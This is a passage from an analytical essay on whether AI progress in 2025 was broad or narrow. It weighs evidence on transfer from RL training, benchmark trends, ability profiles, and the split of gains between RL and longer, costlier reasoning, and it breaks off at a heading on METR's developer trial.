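Leech was more doubtful that training on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, and readers of his essay challenged him. One pointed to Claude Opus 4.5's ability to explain a paper or propose follow-up experiments, and thought a model with only pretraining surely could not do as well. The reader conceded that fine-tuning on enough expert examples might produce the same ability, but only with far more human labour.

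Leech agreed that he hardly ever used a model without RL, but he guessed that spillover to tasks without a checker was less than 10%, or T below 0.1. On his scale, 100% would mean that untrained tasks improved in full proportion to trained ones. He did not know which environments companies trained on, so he could not tell which tasks belonged in the denominator.

One reply included a guess that practice on a closely related task is usually three to ten times less efficient than practice on the task itself. The example was training on olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer.

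The two guesses may be closer than they seem, partly because practice usually has diminishing returns. Suppose every tenfold increase in practice adds 10 points, so that 10,000 tasks add 40 points to the trained skill. If practice is ten times less efficient for the related skill, those tasks are worth 1,000 and add 30 points, so T is 0.75. If gains were proportional to practice, T would be 0.1. Leech was also guessing about uncheckable tasks in general, while the reply concerned closely related ones.

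Another reader suggested that some learned skills might transfer, such as writing notes that don't confuse the model later, and working routines like reading the documentation before writing code and running the tests afterwards. The reader still expected the largest improvements to be specific to the trained task. Leech agreed and added backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning that isn't working, as another skill that might transfer. But he said people had hoped for much more than this a year earlier.

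A later experiment on a much larger model supports the reader's suggestion. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on six outside benchmarks. A comparison of its work before and after training suggested that "a way of finishing work" had transferred. The model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

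The thread also included a possible counterexample. Claude models had been getting better at Pokémon games, apparently without being trained on them. Leech first assumed that the games must be a training target because people talked about them so much, but he accepted the example when a reader pointed to a denial on the project's video stream.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested the disputed kind of transfer directly. It varied the questions a model practised on and whether its rewards came from a program that checked answers or from a reward model, a second model trained to judge quality. With the checking program, performance on open-ended tasks stopped improving early, whatever the questions, and larger gains required the reward model. Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. Practice on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and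 code almost as much as practising those tasks with the checking program.

This favours Leech's side of the argument, although the experiment used short training runs and models that answered without long reasoning. It also suggests that companies don't have to wait for skills to spill over from checkable tasks. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on creative writing by comparing its drafts against written criteria, and human judges preferred its work to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Methods like this make later progress harder to interpret, because a model that gets better at writing may have improved through transfer from mathematics or through direct practice at writing.

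### What small models can and cannot show

These experiments are strong evidence that transfer isn't automatic. One model beat its rival in mathematics but scored almost zero on zebra puzzles, so a high mathematics score doesn't guarantee general reasoning ability. Researchers can also identify causes in these experiments, because they can hold everything fixed except the training.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about the size of T in the leading companies' models. Most of them use Qwen models, which may be unusual. Cheng and colleagues note that other researchers had substantially improved Qwen's mathematics even with random or incorrect rewards, and that this worked much less well on other models. Qwen may have more untapped mathematical skill, in which case experiments on it would make the elicitation view look stronger than it is.

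The effect of model size is also unclear. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that larger models gain more new abilities from RL, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved mainly on the tasks they had practised. Neither group tested a model close to frontier size.

The amount of training differs even more. Cheng and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for about three days on 160 chips, which is at most roughly 4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. A rough estimate in *AI in 2025* puts the RL for xAI's Grok 4 at 2.5 × 10²⁶, about 6,000 times as much. Leech thinks that figure is too high, but a tenth of it would still be about 600 times as much. He also notes that Mechanize, which sells practice tasks, had named 6 × 10²⁶ operations as a budget that might produce notable generalisation. If transfer appears only at that scale, and only with a much wider range of tasks,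 academic experiments would not have shown it.

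## Progress on tasks that labs did not train for

Small experiments can't show how much transfer took place in the leading companies' models, but those models' scores on tasks the companies didn't focus on provide an indirect test. If the faster pace after spring 2024 came from a general rise in ability, progress on those tasks should have sped up too. It should have continued at roughly its old pace if the speedup came from practice at mathematics and programming.

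Rising scores on a neglected task are therefore not enough to show that the acceleration was broad. If scores on such a task rose 6 points a year until 2024, another 6-point rise in 2025 would suggest that the acceleration was narrow. A 14-point rise would suggest that it was broad, and a 10-point rise would suggest partial transfer. This test requires a task that companies didn't train for and results from enough models both before and after the change of pace, which hardly any benchmark provides.

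### How to judge that a task was not a target

Labs seldom publish what they train on, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs to judge whether a lab trained for a task. Researchers can keep their test questions private, which helps keep the questions out of training data but doesn't stop labs from training on similar tasks. Labs are less likely to train for a task that has little commercial value or that a program can't grade, but they may still do so because people talk about it.

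Even the explicit denial of training that persuaded Leech about Claude and Pokémon leaves room for doubt, because it covers only Pokémon games. The reader who proposed the example in the discussion of *AI in 2025* acknowledged that Anthropic might have trained Claude on other video games. Claude's progress at Pokémon may therefore have come from practice at coding, which would be impressive transfer, or from practice at other games, which would be much less impressive.

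The choice of benchmarks can make progress look narrower or broader than it is. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would make progress look narrower. METR has the opposite worry, that researchers build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen.

### WeirdML and the missing acceleration

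WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, comes closest to meeting the requirements. Epoch AI first rescaled each model's accuracy on each problem,

rescaled accuracy = max(0, (accuracy − guessing rate) / (best attainable accuracy − guessing rate)).

If guessing gives 50% on a problem and the best attainable accuracy is 90%, a model that reaches 70% gets a rescaled accuracy of 0.5. Epoch AI then estimated each model's ability with the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single straight line fitted the results best, so models improved at a steady pace on this measure while progress on the other three sped up.

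WeirdML tests programming, which companies trained for heavily, but under conditions they apparently didn't train for. Its limits on attempts and tools keep a model from running and repairing its code many times. If progress didn't speed up even here, the gains from coding practice may have been quite narrow. Or models may have become better at testing and repairing code in general, but WeirdML's rules kept them from using that skill.

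The larger problem is that there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Suppose five models were released at even intervals over a year and their scores are typically off by 2 points. The standard error of the estimated pace would be about 2.5 points a year, so a true pace of 6 points a year could easily be estimated as anything from 1 to 11. Even a doubling of the pace after reasoning models arrived could therefore go unnoticed.

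The forecasting test was also weaker on WeirdML. On METR's time horizons, the curves had to predict the first reasoning models from earlier data. On WeirdML, Epoch AI had to start with models released by January 2025, months after o1-preview, so no curve had to predict the first reasoning models. The WeirdML result favours the narrow reading only modestly.

### Time horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, covered a much wider range of tasks. METR took nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, and calculated the time horizon implied by each model's scores. It ran no new tests. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce that score.

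| Domain | Frontier time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, science questions, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | calculated by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was improving about as fast as other domains, but its time horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling, which is consistent with METR's estimate of about two years.

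This is decent evidence that fast progress wasn't limited to METR's software tasks. It is much weaker evidence about untrained tasks, because companies were training for most of these domains. Mathematics and programming were the main targets, and computer use became a target too, with OpenAI buying hundreds of replicas of websites for training. Self-driving is an outlier, but Tesla's software is a separate system, so its slow progress isn't evidence about how much training a language model on mathematics improves its other skills.

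The computer-use estimates are also rough. For OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks in that domain, METR had only overall scores. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper, so a model could raise its score a lot just by learning to click accurately.

Time horizons don't suit every domain. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from such a small drop would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which mainly reflects that questions about longer videos aren't much harder. METR also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. METR compared how fast each domain was improving but did not test whether the pace in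 each had changed in 2024. That test would be needed to distinguish broad from narrow acceleration.

### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can also test models on familiar kinds of question while preventing them from using the long chains of thought that reasoning models are trained to produce. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this with 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Their 43 benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and several other areas. The prompt and the required answer format kept the model from writing out any reasoning before it answered.

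Ward and colleagues estimated time horizons much as METR does, using human completion times that came partly from measurements and partly from estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days, about half as fast as METR's horizons for models that are allowed to reason in writing. The researchers then replaced human time with the smallest number of tokens that o3-mini needed to solve each question. Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 437 days.

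The slower growth was fairly even across subjects, with doubling times of 246 to 387 days. This suggests that models were improving broadly all along, but much more slowly than the headline measures showed. The 95% range for the main doubling time is 167 to 691 days, or growth of 1.4-fold to 4.5-fold a year. There are too few models, and the range is too wide, to tell whether this kind of progress sped up in 2025. Ward and colleagues also note that having to answer immediately may be unfamiliar to reasoning models, which would make the newer ones look worse than they are.

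Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra far exceeded the trend. Researchers ran it on 37 of the benchmarks, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the questions were too easy to show its limit. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, and their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. A critic objected that Astra might well succeed on some real tasks of two to four hours. Even 15 minutes is more than two doublings above GPT-5.5's horizon, while the old trend predicted less than one doubling in the time between the two models.

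The scores themselves need no such assumptions. The next table gives a selection, all for answers without written reasoning.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The average gain was 19.5 points and the median was 12, so the improvement was broad but uneven. The large gain on chess puzzles looks like general progress because they are not an obvious commercial target, although outsiders can't tell what OpenAI trained the model on. These results came after 2025. They show that a steady trend across 14 models could break within months, but not that progress on the same ability had already sped up in 2025.

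### Whether models became more uneven

Training for particular skills should make a model's abilities more uneven. One way to check is with ADeLe, the set of ability profiles that Leech trusts more than most benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) defines 18 scales, covering skills such as logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and understanding what other people believe. Each scale grades how much of that skill a question demands, from 0 to 5 or above. In one classic puzzle, for example, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she didn't see Anne move it. This puzzle might rate 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning.

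GPT-4o graded 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks in this way. On a sample, its grades had an average correlation of 0.86 with those agreed on by a panel of five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation for each level leaves out questions that demand more than that level on any other scale, so that other difficulties don't affect the result.

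The first reasoning models improved at more than mathematics and logic. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, and smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, were also clearly better at picking out relevant information and at understanding other minds. Knowledge depended mostly on the size of the model. This is some evidence that the gains were broad, since practice at algebra seems unlikely to teach a model what other people believe. But only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds, and such questions often require the model to keep track of who knows what, which is close to a logic puzzle. The models also differed in more than their reasoning training, so other differences may have contributed to the gains.

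For 2025, the evidence comes from Leech's essay, which compares the profiles of four OpenAI models.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of abilities (standard deviation) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Abilities below the predecessor's | none | none | none | 11% |

Two of the 18 abilities (11%) fell. This fits Leech's suggestion that companies may have traded some abilities for others in 2025. The effect is small, though. If every ability had risen by 7%, the spread would also have gone from 0.83 to 0.89, with no change in the shape of the profile. The spread grew most between GPT-3 and GPT-4, before companies used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) at scale, so unevenness is not unique to that method.

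The two falls might not be real losses of ability. Leech used Gemini 3 Pro to review the essay, and one objection in the review was that refusals may count as failures, which would make a more cautious model appear less able. That seems unlikely to explain much, because most of the questions come from academic tests that give a model little reason to refuse, but a few refusals in chemistry or medicine could matter. The table also has no error ranges, and small measurement errors could make two of the 18 abilities appear slightly below their earlier level. However, Leech notes that o1 ran at low reasoning effort, which probably understates its abilities. If o3 ran at a higher setting, its real losses would be larger than they appear.

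Leech thinks nobody had tuned a model to ADeLe yet, because few people knew of it. But while the scales were new, the questions came from well-known benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, which companies may have trained for.

Models' abilities were still somewhat uneven in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy and that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with visual perception questions than with text questions.

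The questions come in families of four close variants, and the top five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across a family. Much of that drop is expected, since a model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right 89% of the time. The exam is good evidence that vision still lagged behind text, but it can't show how fast everyday skills improved in 2025 because it has no results from that year. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the preceding six months, all of it in 2026.

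### How much one general factor explains

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the best argument that progress is broad. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

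These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and nearly any test would rank those two the same way. When a benchmark covers only a year of models, its ranking could differ much more from those of other tests.

Epoch AI also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, captured about half of the variation in the data behind the ECI. Every benchmark had a positive weight. WeirdML's was 0.26, close to the 0.25 and 0.28 of two mathematics tests that companies cared about far more. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled those gaps using similar models, which probably makes the data look a little more uniform than they are.

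A second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That is weak evidence that models need training on each skill.

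In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor weakened over time. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived. Taken at face value, this would mean that models became more specialised just as the pace of progress rose.

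However, the last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that this is too few to confirm the change. By a rough calculation, four unrelated tests taken by four models would produce a first component of about 60% on average, so 64% is barely above what chance would produce. Models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks by then. When every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences are largely noise, and correlations between benchmarks fall even if the models are as general as before.

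The ADeLe Team doubts that such analysis can reveal the structure of AI abilities at all. The team argues that it works for people because human abilities keep much the same structure over time, whereas each generation of models differs from the last. An ability that every current model has, or that every one lacks, produces no variation in scores and therefore no component. The benchmarks are not varied enough either, since Epoch AI's set leaned towards reasoning and mathematics. The team also thinks it inconsistent to describe models as having one to three underlying abilities and also as remarkably uneven.

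Even a very strong general factor would not show that practice on some tasks improves performance on others. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. One is that a single deep ability determines performance on everything, so raising it improves every score. The other is that abilities are separate, but companies work on each one separately because customers want them all. The heavy spending on practice tasks fits the second explanation better, though it doesn't prove it.

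Epoch AI suggests telling the two apart by finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it follows the general factor. WeirdML is about the closest match in the published data. Better models scored higher on it, as expected if the deep ability exists, but progress on it did not speed up when progress on mathematics and software did. The most natural interpretation is that a broad, steady improvement continued through 2025 and that much of the acceleration was specific to tasks companies trained their models on. WeirdML has very little data from before reasoning models, so results from a second neglected benchmark with a longer record could easily overturn that conclusion.

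## How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

Practice on particular tasks can explain part of the faster pace, but reasoning models also use far more computation per question than earlier models did. This affects whether the pace could last, because companies pay for training once but pay for reasoning every time someone uses the model. A $100 million training run adds one cent to the cost of each question if users ask 10 billion questions, and a tenth of a cent if they ask 100 billion. But if longer reasoning raises the running cost of an answer from 1 cent to 30 cents, that cost doesn't fall as users ask more questions.

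A company that gets a gain by making answers 30 times as expensive might have to make them 900 times as expensive as they were originally to get the same gain again. Ord, the philosopher who argued that the boost from reasoning models would fade, doubts that customers would pay for that. Many consumers spend about $1 a day on AI, and he thinks most of them would spend no more than about $10 a day in the near future. Businesses might pay more for work such as coding, though he is sceptical of that too.

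### Splitting one model's advantage

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training. He assumed that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one.

He plotted each model's score on a test against the number of tokens it wrote, using a logarithmic scale for the tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears several times because Epoch AI, which supplied the data, tested it with different limits on its reasoning. Those points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to the score.

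The older model falls slightly below the line. The vertical gap is what the newer model gains when it writes no more than the older one did. The rest of its advantage comes from moving along the line to longer answers. If the older model scores s₀ with n₀ tokens, the newer one writes up to n₁ tokens, and L(n) is the height of the line at n tokens, then

total gain = [L(n₀) − s₀] + [L(n₁) − L(n₀)].

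The first bracket is the gain at a fixed reasoning length, and the second is the gain from longer reasoning. The table gives Ord's results in percentage points.

| Test | Gain at fixed length | Gain from more length | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school contest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder contest problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

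These shares depend on how long the model reasons. On MATH, the newer model wrote up to 30 times as much as the older one, and the gain from length works out to about 19 points for each tenfold increase. If it had written only three times as much, the gain from length would have been about 9 points, or 60% of a smaller total gain.

Ord's split shows how much of the gain users must pay for with every answer. It doesn't mean that Anthropic could have had most of the gain without RL, because, as Ord acknowledges, the training taught the model to make good use of a long chain of thought.

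Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the same data, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, credited training and longer reasoning about equally. It treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement with extended thinking off as the effect of training. But even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. On Ord's line for MATH, that extra length alone would add roughly 6 to 9 points, so his method seems better for separating the two effects. The two analyses also use different units, because Epoch AI converted scores into the amount of extra pretraining that would have produced them.

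Public comparisons also mix the effects of several changes. Anthropic may have improved the pretrained model, or other parts of post-training, between the two releases. Epoch AI inferred the link between them from Anthropic's description of the newer model, without extended thinking, as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Ord replies that any such improvement would strengthen his conclusion, since RL would then account for even less of the gain at fixed length. He is right about that gain, but a better base model might also have made long reasoning more productive, and his method would count that as a gain from length. To separate the causes, a company would have to train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL and test them all under the same token limits.

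### Why more RL looked expensive

Companies might avoid the running costs by putting more computation into RL instead. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used two charts OpenAI published with o1 to estimate how much they would need. One shows o1's score on the AIME mathematics contest rising with RL computation, and the other with computation at inference. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in computation.

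Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or about 30 points per tenfold increase. Using 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, close to half that rate. At half the rate, a 60-point gain takes four tenfold increases instead of two, so RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The figure of 10,000 is a round number. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which would make the figure about 4,300. A longer training curve for o1 and o3 rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which gives about 7,400. If the true slope were 20 points, the figure would be 1,000. Small errors in reading the slope change the result a lot, but RL is much less efficient in all these estimates.

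Ord also compared successive OpenAI models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two tests. This matches his estimate if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not published how much RL it used for GPT-5, and other improvements could account for some of the savings.

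These comparisons also show that longer reasoning explains only part of the improvement in later reasoning models. If ten times as much reasoning adds 30 points on a test, a model that needs a third as many tokens as another to reach the same score would score about 14 points higher at equal length. That is more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained at fixed length on any of the three tests above.

RL was still good value at first because companies had used so little of it. The next table shows how another tenfold increase in RL affects the total cost of training, with the cost of pretraining set to 1.

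| RL before the increase | Total before | Total after | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5-fold |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, was near the low end, using 3.75% as much computation for RL as for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the last row. Ord thought in November that the other leading companies were probably not far behind. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability, and then an end to easy gains. He roughly estimated that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL, which is out of reach.

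Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL, but gives the 10,000-fold estimate little weight because Ord had few data points and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, one method improved more than twice as fast with added computation as GRPO, the common method that compares attempts at the same task. If OpenAI doubled its slope, 100 times more RL would be worth about as much as 100 times more inference. Those experiments were far smaller than o1's training, so they cast doubt on the estimate but don't establish the right number.

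### Larger tasks or more computation per task

Ryan Greenblatt questions what counts as inference scaling. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he points out that models may use more computation because they attempt larger tasks, just as a person charges more for a day's work than for an hour's. He therefore proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of the cost of having a human do the same task.

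Suppose a programmer charges $120 an hour, and an older model can do a one-hour task for $6. Its successor costs $60 per task. The table shows two ways that could happen.

| | Length of task for a human | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| Newer model, larger task | 10 hours | $1,200 | $60 | 5% |
| Newer model, more reasoning on the same task | 1 hour | $120 | $60 | 50% |

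Another tenfold increase in reasoning would raise the cost to $600 per task. If the newer model does ten-hour tasks, the company can repeat the gain, because $600 would be 5% of the human price for a hundred-hour task. If the model only reasons more about one-hour tasks, the company would pay $600 for work that a person does for $120.

Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from models completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of what a human would cost. He makes a partial exception for the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more computation relative to human cost. This is an informed guess, because his charts use invented data to illustrate the idea.

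The distinction supports METR's time horizons more than it undermines Ord's comparison of the two Claude models. Both models answered the same questions, so longer reasoning did raise their cost relative to a person's. But the starting cost may have been tiny. If a contest problem takes a person ten minutes, it costs $20 at $120 an hour. An AI answer that rises from 1 cent to 30 cents still costs only 1.5% of that. Another thirtyfold increase would bring it to $9, and a third increase would bring it to $270, far more than the person costs. Inference scaling therefore had some room left in 2025, but not enough for many more increases of that size.

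### What agents cost on METR's tasks

The disagreement about agents should be easy to settle by comparing two growth rates. If the cost of a task at a model's time horizon doubles faster than the horizon itself, AI is getting more expensive relative to people. Ord tried a similar test in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), two months before Greenblatt's reply. He took a METR chart of performance at different budgets and divided each model's cost by the hours a person would need for the same work.

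Human engineers cost about $120 an hour on this chart. At their most economical, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents for work that would take a human an hour, and o3 cost $40. The models cost much more near the limits of their ability. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total cost per task rose from roughly $10 to $240, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

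Models with longer horizons on the chart generally had higher hourly costs. Ord concluded, on what he called moderate evidence, that unsustainable spending on inference partly drove METR's trend. One exception was Grok 4, which had a much longer horizon than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but the same lowest hourly cost. This is the kind of progress Greenblatt describes.

The cost data are also poor. METR had only estimated prices for OpenAI's models, and Ord suspected that the true costs might be several times lower. In an exchange on *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Greenblatt said the chart shows how agents perform when METR cuts them off early, which differs from asking them to work within a small budget. GPT-5 often submitted its answer near the end of its run, so an early cut-off may make it look worse at low budgets than it is. Ord agreed that this was a good point, and had earlier described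 his evidence as weak and the trend as noisy.

METR (2026) has since proposed a more direct comparison, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and human experts would make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the humans only on budgets below this horizon. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

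After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. At $3,000, an agent would match a human improvement of about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements. Extra spending did not let the older models match them in these runs, which suggests that the newer models had improved in some way that inference scaling alone can't explain. However, the runs covered only one problem, and the developers may have trained the newer models on it. Experiments also made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, so the results are weak evidence about the cost of reasoning.

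### Progress at a fixed price

Another way to remove the effect of higher spending is to measure how fast scores rose at a constant price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined Epoch AI's test results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimated the yearly improvement among models with the best score available for their price, with and without adjusting for the cost of running the test.

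Their rates use a scale on which equal steps correspond to smaller changes in score near 0% and 100%. At those rates, a model that starts at 50% would reach the following scores after a year.

| Test | Without adjusting for price | At a fixed price | Share of progress associated with higher spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 79% | 66% | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 71% | 19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 93% | 90% | 15% |

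Higher spending was therefore associated with about half of the progress on science questions and a much smaller share of the progress on programming and mathematics. This is nearly the reverse of Ord's ranking, in which longer reasoning mattered most on OTIS Mock AIME and least on GPQA. The rankings probably differ because Ord counted tokens across one step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, while Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars across 20 months of progress. During those months, tokens became cheaper and models achieved more with each one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of inference.

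Their estimates are rough too. The SWE-bench result is based on 13 data points. When they used only the seven models that had set records on GPQA, adjusting for price made no difference.

Both sides can find support in the same price data. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. As an example of the falling cost, Epoch AI found that o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total price still fell to about a third.

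### What this implies for the pace after 2025

The data show that the first reasoning models needed much longer answers to get most of their gains on mathematics and science tests, but they don't show that longer answers produced most of the progress during 2025. Ord considers the changes between generations of reasoning models the more important question, and outsiders lack the training data to answer it. Nobody has split the 12.4 points that the frontier gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index that year into gains at a fixed answer length and gains from longer answers.

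If Greenblatt is right, companies can keep extending the tasks that models complete without making AI more expensive relative to people, so inference costs would give no reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI accepts that costs may be high at first but expects falling prices to make this temporary. If a new ability costs ten times what users will pay, and its price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. A constant delay of that length would not slow the rate at which new abilities become affordable. The delay would grow only if each new ability started out further above what users would pay, as Ord expects.

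Ord's view implies that added computation will help less unless companies find something new to scale. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he expected at most a modest slowdown in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He also noted that METR's time horizons might keep rising through higher spending, because METR tries to find the best performance a model can reach at any cost. The fast progress of 2026 therefore fits both his forecast and Greenblatt's reading.

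## What use at work showed

People who use AI models at work spend time checking the answers, and benchmarks don't measure that time. Todd estimates that a model can do an hour-long programming task for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. At that wage, one minute of checking costs $0.50, more than the model does. This helps explain how benchmark scores could rise quickly in 2025 while AI became, in Leech's view, more impressive than useful.

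### When a tool becomes worth using

Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and that instructing a model and checking its answer takes c minutes. The answer is good enough with probability p. If it isn't, the worker discards it and does the task by hand. The average time with the model is then

c + (1 − p)T,

so the model saves time only if p is greater than c/T. The table shows the average saving on a one-hour task.

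| Success rate | Minutes saved if instructing and checking take 30 minutes | Minutes saved if they take 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −18 | 2 |
| 40% | −6 | 14 |
| 60% | 6 | 26 |
| 80% | 18 | 38 |

When a model's answers are slow to check, a rise in its success rate from 20% to 40% gives a worker no reason to start using it, but a rise from 40% to 60% does. Usefulness can therefore stay at zero for years and then rise suddenly, even if ability improves at a constant pace. Workers often repair a flawed answer instead of discarding it, which lowers the success rate at which a model becomes worth using. This threshold also varies between tasks, so total use across an economy should rise more smoothly than one person's use for one task.

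### METR's trial with experienced developers

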